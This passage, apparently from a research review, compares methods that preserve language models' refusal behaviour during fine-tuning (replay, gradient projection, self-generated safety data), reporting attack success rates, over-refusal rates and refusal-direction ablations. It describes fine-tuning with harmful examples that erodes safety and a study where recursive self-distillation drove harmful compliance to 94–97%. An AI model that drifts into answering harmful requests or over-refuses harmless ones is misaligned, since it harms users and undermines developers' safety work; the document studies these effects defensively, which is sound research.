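The comparison with mixing may have been unfair. The safety data for mixing came from BeaverTails, which contains both safe and unsafe answers, and the paper doesn't specify which the team used. Zhang and colleagues had found that random BeaverTails examples made fine-tuned models less safe. SafeAnchor also draws its 500 examples from BeaverTails, but the paper describes those as correct refusals and helpful answers. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used nearly the same share of safety data as the mixing baseline, with the same LoRA rank and number of examples per task, and experience replay reduced Mistral's ASR to 1.0%. Their replay carried more weight in the loss, and they measured refusal but not truthfulness or bias, so the studies don't contradict each other. Still, the result for mixing is weak evidence that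 replay fails over a sequence of tasks.

SafeGrad may also have been at a disadvantage. The original version calculates a new safety gradient at every training step, but Guo, Wu and Yiu recalculated it "per domain step". If that means once per task, the gradient would have been out of date for most of training.

SafeAnchor starts a new LoRA correction $BA$ for each task, but it stores safety directions as changes to the entries of $B$ and $A$. The effect of a change to $B$ depends on $A$, so the old directions have the same effect only if each new correction starts from the same values. LoRA also normally starts with $B$ at zero, which makes the gradient for $A$ zero. A projection calculated at that point doesn't protect $A$, even though changes to $A$ affect the model once $B$ is no longer zero. This is an example of the second-order effect that Springer and colleagues describe, and recalculating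 the directions during a task would help more than waiting until it ends.

SafeAnchor's results still favour projection with regular updates, because the ablation compares versions of one method on the same scale. The size of SafeAnchor's advantage over other methods is much less certain. None of the reported measures covers over-refusal, so some of the retained safety could come from the model refusing too much.

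### Preserving the refusal direction does not preserve safety

Projection methods are based on the assumption that a model stays safe if training leaves the right internal structure unchanged. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested a version of this assumption on models trained with replay. They averaged the model's internal state over 112 harmful requests and over 112 harmless ones, and called the difference between the two averages the *refusal direction*. They measured it at layer 16 in Mistral and layer 12 in Llama.

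They then measured the cosine similarity between each fine-tuned model's direction and the starting model's, where 1 means no change. They also removed each fine-tuned model's own direction from its internal states and counted how many refusals disappeared on 60 other harmful requests. The table shows averages over three task orders.

| | Mistral: cosine | Mistral: ASR | Mistral: refusals removed | Llama: cosine | Llama: ASR | Llama: refusals removed |
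|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.000 | 52.1% | 42% | 1.000 | 5.8% | 69% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.737 | 69.6% | −29% | 0.891 | 38.3% | 65% |
| ER (answers) | 0.718 | 1.0% | 19% | 0.827 | 1.2% | 6% |
| DER (logits) | 0.976 | 46.7% | 32% | 0.995 | 4.9% | 71% |
| DER++ (both) | 0.960 | 7.1% | 30% | 0.992 | 1.4% | 54% |

On Mistral, DER kept the refusal direction almost unchanged, but the model answered nearly half of the harmful requests. ER changed the direction about as much as plain fine-tuning did, yet one model answered 1.0% of harmful requests and the other 69.6%. DER and DER++ had similar cosines but very different attack success rates (ASRs). The cosine therefore measures how close a model is to its starting point, which indicates safety only if the starting point was safe. Llama with DER, for example, had a cosine of 0.995 and an ASR slightly below the original.

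Llama with ER refused all 60 requests, and removing the refusal direction eliminated only 6% of those refusals. Training on stored answers evidently gave the model another way to refuse. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado point out that this other way could be a different direction or the same kind of signal at another layer, since they examined only one layer per model. A projection that protected the original direction in that model would protect something that refusal no longer depended on.

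After plain fine-tuning, Llama's behaviour was closer to the account in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. The model refused less often, but removing its refusal direction still eliminated 65% of the remaining refusals, almost the same share as in the starting model. The negative figure for Mistral means that it refused slightly more often after the removal. Mistral refused only about nine of the 60 requests to begin with, so that result depends on two or three answers.

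## Can a model rehearse on examples it writes itself?

A developer who downloads a chat model usually gets the weights without the data used to make it safe. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, tried to preserve safety behaviour in four open chat models, and only OLMo2 came with its training data. Generative replay replaces the missing data with examples the model writes itself.

A trained model can reproduce much of its training data. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that prompts built from the special markers of a chat format make models output text identical or very close to real fine-tuning examples. The researchers could confirm this only on models with published training data.

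### From digits to language models

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay*, paired two networks, a generator $G$ that produces images and a solver $S$ that labels them. When task $i$ arrives, the old generator produces images $x'$ resembling those from earlier tasks, and the old solver labels them. The new solver trains on a mixture of real and generated data:

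$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_i) = r\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_i}\big[\ell(S_{\theta_i}(x),\,y)\big] + (1-r)\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim G_{i-1}}\big[\ell(S_{\theta_i}(x'),\,S_{\theta_{i-1}}(x'))\big].$$

Here $D_i$ is the new task's data, $\ell$ is the loss on one example, and $r$ is the weight of the new task. A new generator trains on the same mixture of images, so it can produce examples of every task so far.

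Shin and colleagues first trained a chain of five solvers on handwritten digits. The first learned from real images, and each later one only from its predecessor's output. Accuracy fell from 98.81% to 98.56% along the chain. In another experiment, a network learned the digits two at a time. Generative replay preserved its accuracy on earlier digits, but replaying random noise with the old solver's labels did not, so the generated inputs have to resemble the real ones. The method depends heavily on the generator's quality, and Shin and colleagues lost some accuracy on photographs of house numbers. Van de Ven and colleagues add that good generators are hard to train when tasks arrive one at a time or the data are complex.

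A language model already generates text, so it doesn't need a separate generator. In *LAMOL*, Sun, Ho and Lee (2019) trained the smallest version of GPT-2 both to answer questions and to write whole training examples when given a special token. Before each new task, they had the model write examples of its earlier tasks and mixed these into the new data.

Self-synthesised rehearsal (SSR) extends this idea to larger models. Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, gave the original pretrained model two examples of an old task and had it write more. The latest fine-tuned model then rewrote the answers in these new examples. The researchers grouped the results by similarity and kept examples near the centre of each group.

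The table compares self-written examples with the same number of real ones. The scores in different rows use different measures.

| Average task score | Plain fine-tuning | Self-written examples | Real examples | All tasks trained together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMOL, three tasks | 39.3 | 79.7 | 81.0 | 81.5 |
| LAMOL, five tasks | 51.5 | 73.1 | 76.0 | 76.6 |
| SSR on Llama-2-7b, five tasks | 19.0 | 52.2 | 50.3 | 53.1 |

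GPT-2 did better when it rehearsed on real examples than on examples it wrote itself. It scored 74.5 on the five tasks with real examples amounting to 5% of the new data, and lower with self-written examples amounting to 20%. Some of the examples it wrote mixed up tasks. For instance, one followed a passage about a television series with a question about whether the review was positive.

With Llama-2, rehearsing self-written examples worked slightly better than rehearsing real ones. Huang and colleagues found that much of the benefit came from the answers. Scores also improved when they kept the real prompts but replaced the answers with the latest model's own. A model's own answers are already probable under its weights, so rehearsing them conflicts less with what it has learned since.

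Rehearsing answers in the model's own words preserves skills that the model performs well, but the advantage is less clear-cut for refusal. If the model answers a harmful request, the same procedure rehearses the harmful answer. Dark experience replay has the same weakness because it copies the starting model's logits. The SSR experiments included Llama-2-7b-chat, which has had safety training, but the team measured only its task scores, though they warn that self-written examples may contain unsafe content.

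### How GR-SAP writes its safety examples

GR-SAP adapts generative replay to refusal and corrects the model's bad answers before rehearsing them. It works as follows:

1. For each of 38 topics, such as weapons, theft or privacy violations, the program tells the model that it refused a request on that topic and asks it to repeat the request. The program also supplies the opening words of the reply, so the model continues with the request itself. It collects 512 candidates per topic.
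2. It removes the 5% of requests that a small language model finds most predictable and the 5% it finds least predictable, along with near-duplicates and requests unrelated to the topic.
3. It sends the remaining requests to the model as ordinary prompts and records the answers.
4. WildGuard, a model that detects harmful answers, checks each one. When it flags an answer, the program repeats the request with an instruction to refuse and stores the refusal instead.
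5. The safety examples make up 10% of the fine-tuning data. Up to half of them are corrected refusals, if there are enough.

Generating and filtering the data takes about 13 minutes on one graphics processor, and a developer can reuse the data for later tasks. Usually fewer than 10% of the answers need correction, so a random sample would include few corrected examples. Fang and colleagues include more because they consider the requests in these examples close to the boundary between answering and refusing.

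### Two sources of error

Suppose that the original safety data have requests drawn from $D_s$ and answers from $\mu_s$, while the self-written data have requests from $\hat D$ and answers from the model's own distribution $P_\theta$. If $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the original requests, the KL divergence between the two data sets splits into two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{original}\,\|\,\text{self-written}) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(D_s\,\|\,\hat D) + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu_s\,\|\,P_\theta)\big].$$

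The first part is the mismatch between requests, and the second is the mismatch between answers to the same request. The equation holds for any pair of data sets, so it shows where errors can arise but not how large they are.

Fang and colleagues argue that the mismatches in requests and in answers are both small. For OLMo2, they compared the data using MAUVE, a similarity measure that gives identical collections a score of 1. The self-written requests scored 0.455 against the original ones, compared with 0.252 to 0.316 for three public safety collections. With answers included, the self-written data scored 0.646 and the public collections 0.219 to 0.265. The self-written data are clearly closer to the original, but 0.455 is not strong evidence that the mismatch in requests is small. The team did not measure the mismatch in answers directly, but assume it is negligible because safety training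 pushes a model towards the original answers.

They then use a bound from a 2025 theoretical paper by Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues. If a share $r$ of the training data is self-written, the safety gap after fine-tuning is

$$G_s = O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\right) + O\big(\mathrm{TV}(\hat D, D_s)\big) + O\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{TV}(\mu_s, P_\theta)]\big) + O\big(\mathbb{E}[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu_s\,\|\,P_\theta)]\big), \qquad \lambda = \frac{r}{1-r},$$

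where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The gap is therefore small if the mismatches are small and the safety data have enough weight. The bound applies to weights that minimise the combined loss within a closed convex set, which real training may not find. Its constants are also unknown. At $r = 0.1$, $1/\lambda$ is 9, but this does not translate into a rate of harmful answers.

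The analysis also assumes that the stored answers are the model's own, but GR-SAP replaces the harmful ones. The analysis therefore applies to GR-SAP without this replacement step, a version that did little to preserve Llama's safety behaviour in the experiments.

### Results on four models

Fang and colleagues fine-tuned each model separately on five tasks: two sets of mathematics problems, sentence completion, pronoun resolution and medical exam questions. They again used WildGuard to identify harmful answers, testing the models on four collections of requests. The table's figures for the fine-tuned models are averages over the five tasks, with three runs of each.

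| Harmful answers | OLMo2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.60% | 3.73% | 12.39% | 37.25% |
| No safety data | 0.95% | 6.28% | 16.41% | 45.54% |
| 10% Aegis | 2.53% | 3.62% | 11.78% | 12.81% |
| 10% BeaverTails | 14.01% | 31.60% | 42.21% | 43.42% |
| 10% original safety data | 0.60% | – | – | – |
| 10% GR-SAP | 0.50% | 0.58% | 10.70% | 13.68% |

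Every model gave fewer harmful answers after fine-tuning with GR-SAP than it did before fine-tuning. On OLMo2, GR-SAP did as well as the original safety data, with a difference of 0.1 points, which is no larger than the variation between runs. This comparison favoured the original data in one respect, because some of them came from WildGuard's data set and WildJailbreak, which also supplied two of the four tests. But OLMo2 lost little safety even without protection, so it is an easy test of whether self-written data can replace the originals.

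Most task scores stayed within about a point of those from plain fine-tuning. The main exception was Mistral, whose accuracy fell from 56.9% to 52.7% on medical questions and from 82.4% to 73.1% on pronoun resolution, though its scores varied widely between runs.

The team used WildGuard both to choose which training answers to correct and to grade the final models, so a harmful answer that WildGuard missed could pass both checks. A second judge, Llama Guard 3, gave similar averages for three of the starting models but scored Mistral at 23.6%, compared with WildGuard's 37.3%. The team did not use Llama Guard 3 to grade the fine-tuned models.

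### Correction did more than rehearsal

An ablation on OLMo2 and Llama shows how much each step contributed. The filters on requests are cumulative, and the last two rows show alternative ways to handle harmful answers.

| Harmful answers after fine-tuning | OLMo2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No safety data | 0.95% | 6.28% |
| Raw self-written data | 0.55% | 5.91% |
| Filtered by predictability | 0.54% | 5.72% |
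| Near-duplicates also removed | 0.55% | 6.24% |
| Unrelated requests also removed | 0.57% | 5.99% |
| Harmful answers dropped | 0.55% | 4.99% |
| Harmful answers corrected | 0.50% | 0.58% |

On OLMo2, replaying the raw data brought harmful answers back to about their original rate, and processing the data further made little difference. Generative replay should have this effect on a model that already answers well.

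The raw data lowered Llama's rate of harmful answers by only 0.37 percentage points, which is within the variation between runs. Even after the program removed the harmful answers from the data, the rate stayed above the starting model's 3.73%. Correcting those answers instead of removing them lowered the rate by another 4.41 points, more than three quarters of the total improvement over plain fine-tuning. Most of GR-SAP's benefit on Llama therefore came from new safety training on requests that the model had handled badly.

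The corrected version may also have shown the model more difficult requests, because corrected refusals could make up as much as half of the safety data. Training on the same requests in the same proportions, with and without correction, would separate the effect of this difference from that of the correction itself.

Two related methods for reasoning models also use corrected or filtered answers. According to *Safety for Whom?* (2026), UnsafeChain takes difficult prompts that drew unsafe answers and corrects those answers to build training data. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), a frozen copy of the model writes refusals when instructed to refuse, and a guard model removes the bad ones. According to the paper, the guard model limits the quality of the data, and the method may not work on a model without earlier safety training.

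### Why public safety data can do harm

Fang and colleagues removed every BeaverTails example with an empty answer or an "unsafe" label, but mixing in the rest still raised Llama's rate of harmful answers to five times that of plain fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues found similar damage from BeaverTails and attributed it to noisy examples, so the problem does not seem specific to one training setup.

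The quality of the answers in public safety data probably matters more than how closely the data match what the model originally learned. By GR-SAP's similarity scores, BeaverTails and Aegis were about equally far from OLMo2's original safety data, and the answers in BeaverTails were slightly closer. Yet BeaverTails raised OLMo2's rate of harmful answers to 14.01%, while Aegis raised it to 2.53%. An answer that engages with a dangerous request can be labelled "safe" if it gives no usable help, but training on many such answers may teach a model to engage where it used to refuse. Zhang and colleagues also cite research that links the loss of safety to a mismatch between the safety data and the new task's data.

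Aegis is a reasonable substitute for GR-SAP on some models. It worked slightly better on Mistral and nearly as well on Qwen, but it harmed OLMo2, which was already very safe. A developer can't tell from a collection's reputation whether it will improve a particular model, so they should test the model after a short training run before using the collection as a replay buffer.

### More than 10% can be too much

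Self-written safety data also worked less well in larger amounts. When Fang and colleagues raised the share of this data from 10% to 30%, Llama's rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak rose from 0.86% to 8.07% after training on one set of mathematics problems and from 0.62% to 4.54% after training on the other. They suggest that the extra data add noise and weaken the model's refusal boundary.

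Another explanation is that the corrected refusals may have run out. A 30% share of 7,168 training examples is about 2,150 safety examples, and if half of those were corrected, the mix would need about 1,075 corrected refusals. The program generates 19,456 requests, but it filters many of them out and usually corrects fewer than 10% of the answers. If there were too few corrected examples, ordinary answers would fill the remaining places and dilute the corrected ones, which helped Llama most. Raising the safety share while keeping the proportion of corrected answers fixed could test this.

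### The missing test for over-refusal

Fang and colleagues report no over-refusal rates in the main text or the appendix, and their task scores can't fill the gap.

GR-SAP may make a model more cautious because its prompt asks only for requests that the model supposedly refused, and the method does not add helpful answers to harmless requests that sound alarming. The correction step can also turn a helpful answer into a refusal. One of the team's examples of an unsafe answer is Llama agreeing to describe a murder scene for a crime novel. Many people would consider that request legitimate, and a model that rehearses refusing it may also start refusing other requests for fiction.

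In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, experience replay made Mistral much more cautious, even when the buffer included some harmless requests. Llama's 0.58% with GR-SAP does not rule out a similar change.

The comparison with OLMo2's original data has the same gap. That data includes WildJailbreak, which contains both harmful and harmless requests, so training on it might cause less over-refusal than GR-SAP does.

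### Rehearsing over several rounds

GR-SAP generates its examples from the starting model, and its experiments fine-tune on one task at a time. A developer fine-tuning on several tasks in a row could keep those examples or have the latest model write new ones before each task. New examples would also cover what the model has learned since, but they could pass errors from one round to the next.

*Model collapse* is the decline that follows repeated training on generated data. In its early stage, according to *Context Collapse* (2026), rare patterns fade while average performance seems stable. LAMOL has a related problem, because early tasks shrink as a share of the training data. If self-written examples equal 1% of each new task's data, the first task makes up about 1% of the training data during the second task but only about 0.01% during the third. Sun, Ho and Lee addressed this by giving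 each task its own token and generating equal numbers of examples for each. GR-SAP's list of topics should similarly keep broad kinds of harm represented, but not rare requests within a topic.

Suppose that one subtle kind of harmful request makes up 0.2% of the requests a model generates, and that each round samples 717 requests, which is 10% of a small training set. Each round then has a 24% chance of including no requests of that kind. If the model never generated that kind again after a round without it, the chance of losing it within five rounds would be 74%. Losing it would hardly change the average refusal rate.

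Nobody seems to have tested how repeated generative replay affects refusal. The closest evidence comes from *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026). The researchers took 20 harmful prompts that their models did not answer harmfully. At each step, they added a harmless cue, such as the word "Excellent", to the prompt and had the model write an answer. They then trained it to give the same answer without the cue, and the updated model wrote the next answer.

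Phi-4 14B's rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from 26% to 94%, and Qwen3 14B's rose from 31% to 97%. Scores on mathematics and instruction following did not fall. The researchers chose the training stage with the most harmful behaviour on a validation set, so these figures show how bad the effect can get rather than a typical result. The change was concentrated in the first few tokens of the answers, where Qi and colleagues had found that safety training has most of its effect.

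Neither training on the starting model's own safe answers nor repeating the procedure with a frozen copy of the starting model as the teacher had this effect. The harm occurred only when the teacher changed along with the student, so that each small shift became the starting point for the next. Generative replay has no added cue pushing the model in one direction, so it might not drift in the same way, but the result is still a reason to take refusals from the frozen starting model. SSR instead uses the latest model's answers because it also has to preserve recently learned tasks.

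Fixed self-written answers fit the model less well as it changes during training. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) instead has the model write new answers throughout training, while a frozen copy of the model with extra safety instructions supplies the target probabilities for each token. This gave a better balance between safety and reasoning than training on fixed answers.

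In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) also studied repeated self-training. Qwen2.5-7B models set themselves coding problems and learned from solving them for 200 steps, and their safety on HarmBench gradually declined. The experiment shows that self-training can weaken safety, but the training included no safety rehearsal, so we can't tell whether rehearsal would prevent or worsen the loss.

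An outside check can stop some errors from spreading. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) argues that programs should have to compile or run correctly before a model trains on them, because a model cannot reliably filter its own work. GR-SAP uses WildGuard as the outside check, but only for harmful answers. If the model refuses a harmless request, WildGuard would usually treat the refusal as safe, and the model would rehearse it. Repeated rounds could therefore make the model increasingly cautious while its rate of harmful answers stayed low. To prevent this, a developer would need to check the self-written examples for needless refusals as well as harmful answers, and measure both kinds of error after every round.

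## Which method wins when they are tested side by side?

Most of the studies described so far focus on one remedy, and they use different models and tests, so we can't tell from their figures which remedy is best. Alssum and colleagues compared several under the same conditions: dark experience replay (DER), A-GEM's gradient projection, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), Learning without Forgetting (LwF), the merging method MagMax, and a form of replay called Refresh Learning.

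### One safety-trained model, three new tasks

Alssum and colleagues gave the pretrained Llama 2 7B safety training on 10,000 harmful and harmless requests. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on 5,000 school mathematics problems, 5,000 film-review sentences to label as positive or negative, or 10,000 Python exercises. Methods that use stored examples had a buffer of safety examples equal to 5% of the new data, or 250 for mathematics and sentiment and 500 for code. The attack success rate (ASR) is averaged over three collections of harmful requests, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge.

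LwF has no buffer. In this version, it compares the last hidden state $h$, the list of numbers from which a network computes its logits, in the model being trained and in the safety-trained model. It does so only on the customer's data:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LwF}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\big[\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{safe}}(x)\rVert_2^2\big].$$

LoRA usually leaves the final layer unchanged, so a model with the same hidden state as before gives the same answer. The penalty therefore hinders learning wherever the new task requires a different answer.

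Refresh Learning trains on stored refusals, but before each ordinary training step it makes the model slightly worse at the new task. This "unlearning" step adds

$$\gamma F^{-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \text{noise}$$

to the weights, where $\gamma$ is a small step size and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix measured on the safety task. Moving along the gradient raises the loss, and multiplying by $F^{-1}$ makes the change largest where it matters least to safety. The aim is to clear out unimportant detail so that the model doesn't memorise old examples too closely.

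### Results with harmless data

This table shows the attack success rate (ASR) and the new-task score for each method. The code score is the share of problems in the HumanEval test that the model solved on its first attempt.

| Llama 2 7B | Maths: ASR | Maths: score | Sentiment: ASR | Sentiment: score | Code: ASR | Code: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 6.2% | 95.4% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
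| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.7% | 94.4% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2% | 22.0% | 0.2% | 87.3% | 0.0% | 20.1% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 1.6% | 95.4% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 2.1% | 94.5% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 22.8% | 2.2% | 90.4% | 9.3% | 14.6% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 1.6% | 92.2% | 8.7% | 8.5% |

The three methods with a buffer kept ASR below 2% on every task. The differences between them are too small to rank the methods, since Alssum and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. Many of the differences in task score are small too. On HumanEval, for example, DER solved only three fewer of the 164 problems than plain fine-tuning did.

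A-GEM is arguably the best method in this table. It matched plain fine-tuning on sentiment and code, scored 2.2 points lower on mathematics, and was almost as safe as DER. It also held up over about 3,000 training steps on mathematics, which is encouraging because Springer and colleagues had raised doubts about projection in long runs. A-GEM recalculates the safety gradient throughout training, so it does not rely on a direction measured at the start.

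The sentiment task is a weak test of any remedy, because plain fine-tuning on it left ASR at only 6.2%. This is surprising, since Bach and colleagues found that short-answer tasks such as classification did the most damage, yet here sentiment labels did much less than worked mathematics solutions. A model that has learned to reply with one word might also answer a harmful request with one word, which a judge would call safe. The low ASR would then be weak evidence that the model still refuses. Refusal rates on harmful requests would show whether it does.

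EWC did poorly in several comparisons. In Bach and colleagues' four-task sequence, it roughly halved Qwen2.5's average attack success rate (ASR) but barely lowered Llama-3.1's. In Guo, Wu and Yiu's SafeAnchor study, it raised Llama's final safety score from 43.6 to 52.1, still far below the initial 91.4. EWC probably does poorly because it estimates a weight's importance from gradients on safety examples. Those gradients are tiny when a model refuses with near certainty, so the penalty can be weak on the weights that refusal depends on.

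A stronger penalty might help on mathematics, where EWC learned the task well but lost much of its safety. But on code, EWC solved fewer than half as many problems as plain fine-tuning and still had an ASR of 8.7%. MagMax had a similar problem on code. For each weight, it keeps the change from whichever training stage moved that weight further, so a large change from the new task can replace a smaller one that the model needs for refusal. A large change from earlier training can likewise replace a smaller one that the new skill needs.

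### When a tenth of the data is harmful

Alssum and colleagues next replaced a tenth of the customer's data with harmful requests and harmful answers. They tested DER, A-GEM and LwF again and added three methods from research on safe fine-tuning: Safe LoRA, SafeInstr (Bianchi and colleagues' method, which mixes in safety examples) and Lisa, which alternates between safety data and the customer's data. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this alternation bi-state optimisation.

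| Llama 2 7B, 10% harmful data | Maths: ASR | Maths: score | Sentiment: ASR | Sentiment: score | Code: ASR | Code: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 76.7% | 22.4% | 78.3% | 94.5% | 86.9% | 20.1% |
| SafeInstr | 5.8% | 21.4% | 6.4% | 94.7% | 7.2% | 19.5% |
| Lisa | 1.8% | 20.0% | 6.6% | 95.1% | 1.2% | 17.1% |
| Safe LoRA | 24.4% | 23.0% | 72.4% | 94.7% | 35.5% | 18.3% |
| DER | 2.3% | 20.8% | 5.9% | 94.3% | 1.7% | 19.5% |
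| A-GEM | 16.6% | 20.6% | 15.0% | 94.6% | 6.8% | 17.7% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 2.1% | 94.5% | 4.3% | 18.3% |

A-GEM was no longer among the safest methods, with attack success rates between 6.8% and 16.6%. DER's rates stayed at or below 5.9%. Lisa was about as safe as DER but scored slightly lower on mathematics and code.

This order does not hold in other experiments. When Yi and colleagues tested SafeGrad on Gemma-3-4B, also with 10% harmful data, Lisa and the mixing method both performed much worse than on Llama 2, and Lisa performed worse than mixing. The two teams used different models, safety data and amounts of training, any of which could change the order.

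### Why projection suffers when the objectives conflict

Training on harmless data mostly changes a model in different ways than training on refusals does, but training on harmful answers pushes it in the opposite direction from safety training. Alssum and colleagues attribute A-GEM's decline to this conflict, and a small calculation shows how the projection can fail to prevent damage.

Suppose a model has two weights, and the stored examples sampled for one training step give a safety gradient of $(1, 0)$. The sample happens to contain no requests about a second kind of harm, which have a safety gradient of $(1, 1)$. A harmful training example of that second kind has the opposite gradient, $(-1, -1)$. A-GEM corrects this to $(0, -1)$, whose dot product with $(1, 0)$ is zero. Its dot product with $(1, 1)$ is −1, compared with −2 before the correction, so half of the damage to the second kind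 of refusal remains. On ordinary data, the remaining damage is small and may partly cancel out, but on harmful examples it adds up because their gradients keep pointing in the same direction.

A-GEM also has no way to undo damage that has already happened. It blocks an update that would raise the loss on the sampled refusals, but it never trains on those refusals to bring the loss back down. DER does. If one weight has moved a distance $d$ from its safe value, a penalty of $\alpha d^2$ pulls it back with a force of $2\alpha d$. Against a steady harmful pull $p$, the weight comes to rest at

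$$d = \frac{p}{2\alpha},$$

so more harmful data shifts the resting point without causing an endless drift. SafeGrad, which adds a pull of this kind to A-GEM's correction, likewise kept ASR low as the share of harmful data grew.

Alssum and colleagues raised the share of harmful examples further, using mathematics as the new task.

| ASR on Llama 2 7B | No harmful data | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
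| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 84.8% |
| Lisa | 0% | 1.8% | 3.9% | 7.1% |
| DER | 0.5% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| LwF | 2.8% | 2.7% | 55.6% | 59.9% |

DER's mathematics score never fell below 20.0%, and Lisa's never fell below 18.6%. Some decline was inevitable because harmful examples replaced mathematics problems while the total amount of data stayed the same.

LwF collapsed between 10% and 20%. Alssum and colleagues cite earlier research in which distillation became difficult when the new model's training data differed greatly from the old model's. LwF also doesn't train on a separate set of refusals. On a harmful training example, one part of its loss pushes the model towards the harmful answer and the other towards the safe model's hidden state. With enough such examples, the first part may outweigh the second.

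The figures for 10% harmful data need checking, though. In the two larger tables, LwF's ASRs with and without harmful data match to the decimal place on all three tasks, and so do two of its three task scores. No other method has matches like these, and the test with rising shares of harmful data gives a slightly different ASR, 2.8%, for mathematics without harmful data. One set of results may have replaced the other by mistake, in which case LwF might already fail at 10%. Its failure at 20% is better supported, because the result at 30% is similar.

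### Over-refusal changes the order

Alssum and colleagues measured over-refusal for three of the methods after training with 10% harmful data. The rates are averages over XSTest, OR-Bench and its difficult subset.

| Harmless requests refused | Maths | Sentiment | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Lisa | 18.0% | 8.5% | 23.5% |
| DER | 14.4% | 8.9% | 16.1% |
| LwF | 3.0% | 1.4% | 2.1% |

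By these figures, LwF offers the best balance at this level of harmful data, if its ASRs are correct. After mathematics training, it would have answered 2.7% of harmful requests and refused only 3.0% of harmless ones. DER had about the same ASR but refused nearly five times as many harmless requests.

Alssum and colleagues suggest that DER and Lisa refuse more because both use extra safety data during fine-tuning. The rates alone are not enough to confirm this, because they do not include the safety-trained model's refusal rate before fine-tuning. If that model already refused 14% of these requests, DER preserved its behaviour and LwF made it less cautious. If it refused 3%, DER made it more cautious. The contents of DER's buffer could also matter. Safety training included harmless requests, but the team describes the buffer as unsafe prompts with refusals, so replaying it would not remind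 the model to answer harmless requests that sound alarming.

There are no over-refusal rates for A-GEM, Refresh Learning, EWC or MagMax, and none for any method after training on harmless data alone. We therefore can't tell whether the models with near-zero ASRs in the first comparison also refuse harmless requests. Refresh Learning's 0.0% on code, for instance, could come from a model that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests very well or from one that refuses too readily.

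### Smaller buffers and other models

Lisa, like DER, still worked with a buffer of only 50 examples, equal in size to 1% of the new data. On mathematics with 10% harmful data, Lisa's attack success rate (ASR) was 3.1% with 50 buffer examples and 1.8% with 250.

Changing the model made a bigger difference. The team repeated the mathematics test on Mistral 7B and the smaller Gemma 2 2B, again training the pretrained versions for safety first.

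| | Mistral: ASR | Gemma: ASR | Mistral: maths score | Gemma: maths score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 83.7% | 78.8% | 49.8% | 30.4% |
| DER | 7.1% | 4.0% | 48.2% | 32.6% |
| LwF | 12.5% | 11.1% | 36.6% | 28.2% |
| Lisa | 19.5% | 0.6% | 48.4% | 21.0% |

Lisa was the safest method on Gemma but lost 9.4 points in mathematics, and it was the least safe of the three on Mistral. LwF lost 13.2 points in mathematics on Mistral, so its good results on Llama 2 did not generalise. DER was the only method with an ASR below 10% on both models, and its mathematics score was 1.6 points below plain fine-tuning on Mistral and 2.2 points above it on Gemma. This is the best evidence for Alssum and colleagues' conclusion that DER is the most reliable of the methods they tested. They do not say whether these runs included harmful data, and they did not measure over-refusal on either model.

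### Why did DER leave another Mistral model unsafe?

In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's replay experiments, Mistral still answered 46.7% of harmful requests after DER, compared with 7.1% in Alssum and colleagues' experiments. The most obvious explanation is that DER copies the starting model. Alssum and colleagues had just trained their model to refuse, while Ruellan and Benavides-Prado started from a public chat model that already answered 52.1% of the harmful requests in HarmBench.

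Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's data provide a good test of this explanation, because they trained Llama-3-8B in the same way as Mistral, with the same tasks, buffer size and judge. They also used three other collections of harmful requests.

| ASR | Mistral: start | Mistral: DER | Llama: start | Llama: DER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 52.1% | 46.7% | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| AdvBench | 35.8% | 30.3% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
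| JailbreakBench | 41.0% | 39.0% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| OR-Bench, harmful part | 43.1% | 37.4% | 4.1% | 2.9% |

With DER, the ASR ended slightly below its starting value in all eight cases and did not change in the single Gemma run. DER can therefore leave a model with a very low ASR after three consecutive tasks if the model was safe to begin with. A difference in starting models alone could explain a gap as large as the one between the two Mistral results.

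Other differences probably contributed. The choice of test requests matters, since Mistral's ASR with DER was 16 points lower on AdvBench than on HarmBench, and AdvBench is one of the three collections in Alssum and colleagues' average. The studies also used different judges, a HarmBench classifier in one and Llama Guard 3 in the other. When Fang and colleagues graded a similar Mistral chat model, Llama Guard 3 flagged fewer than two thirds as many answers as WildGuard did. If the gap between judges were the same here, grading with Llama Guard 3 would reduce DER's 30.3% on AdvBench to about 19%, which is still well above 7.1%.

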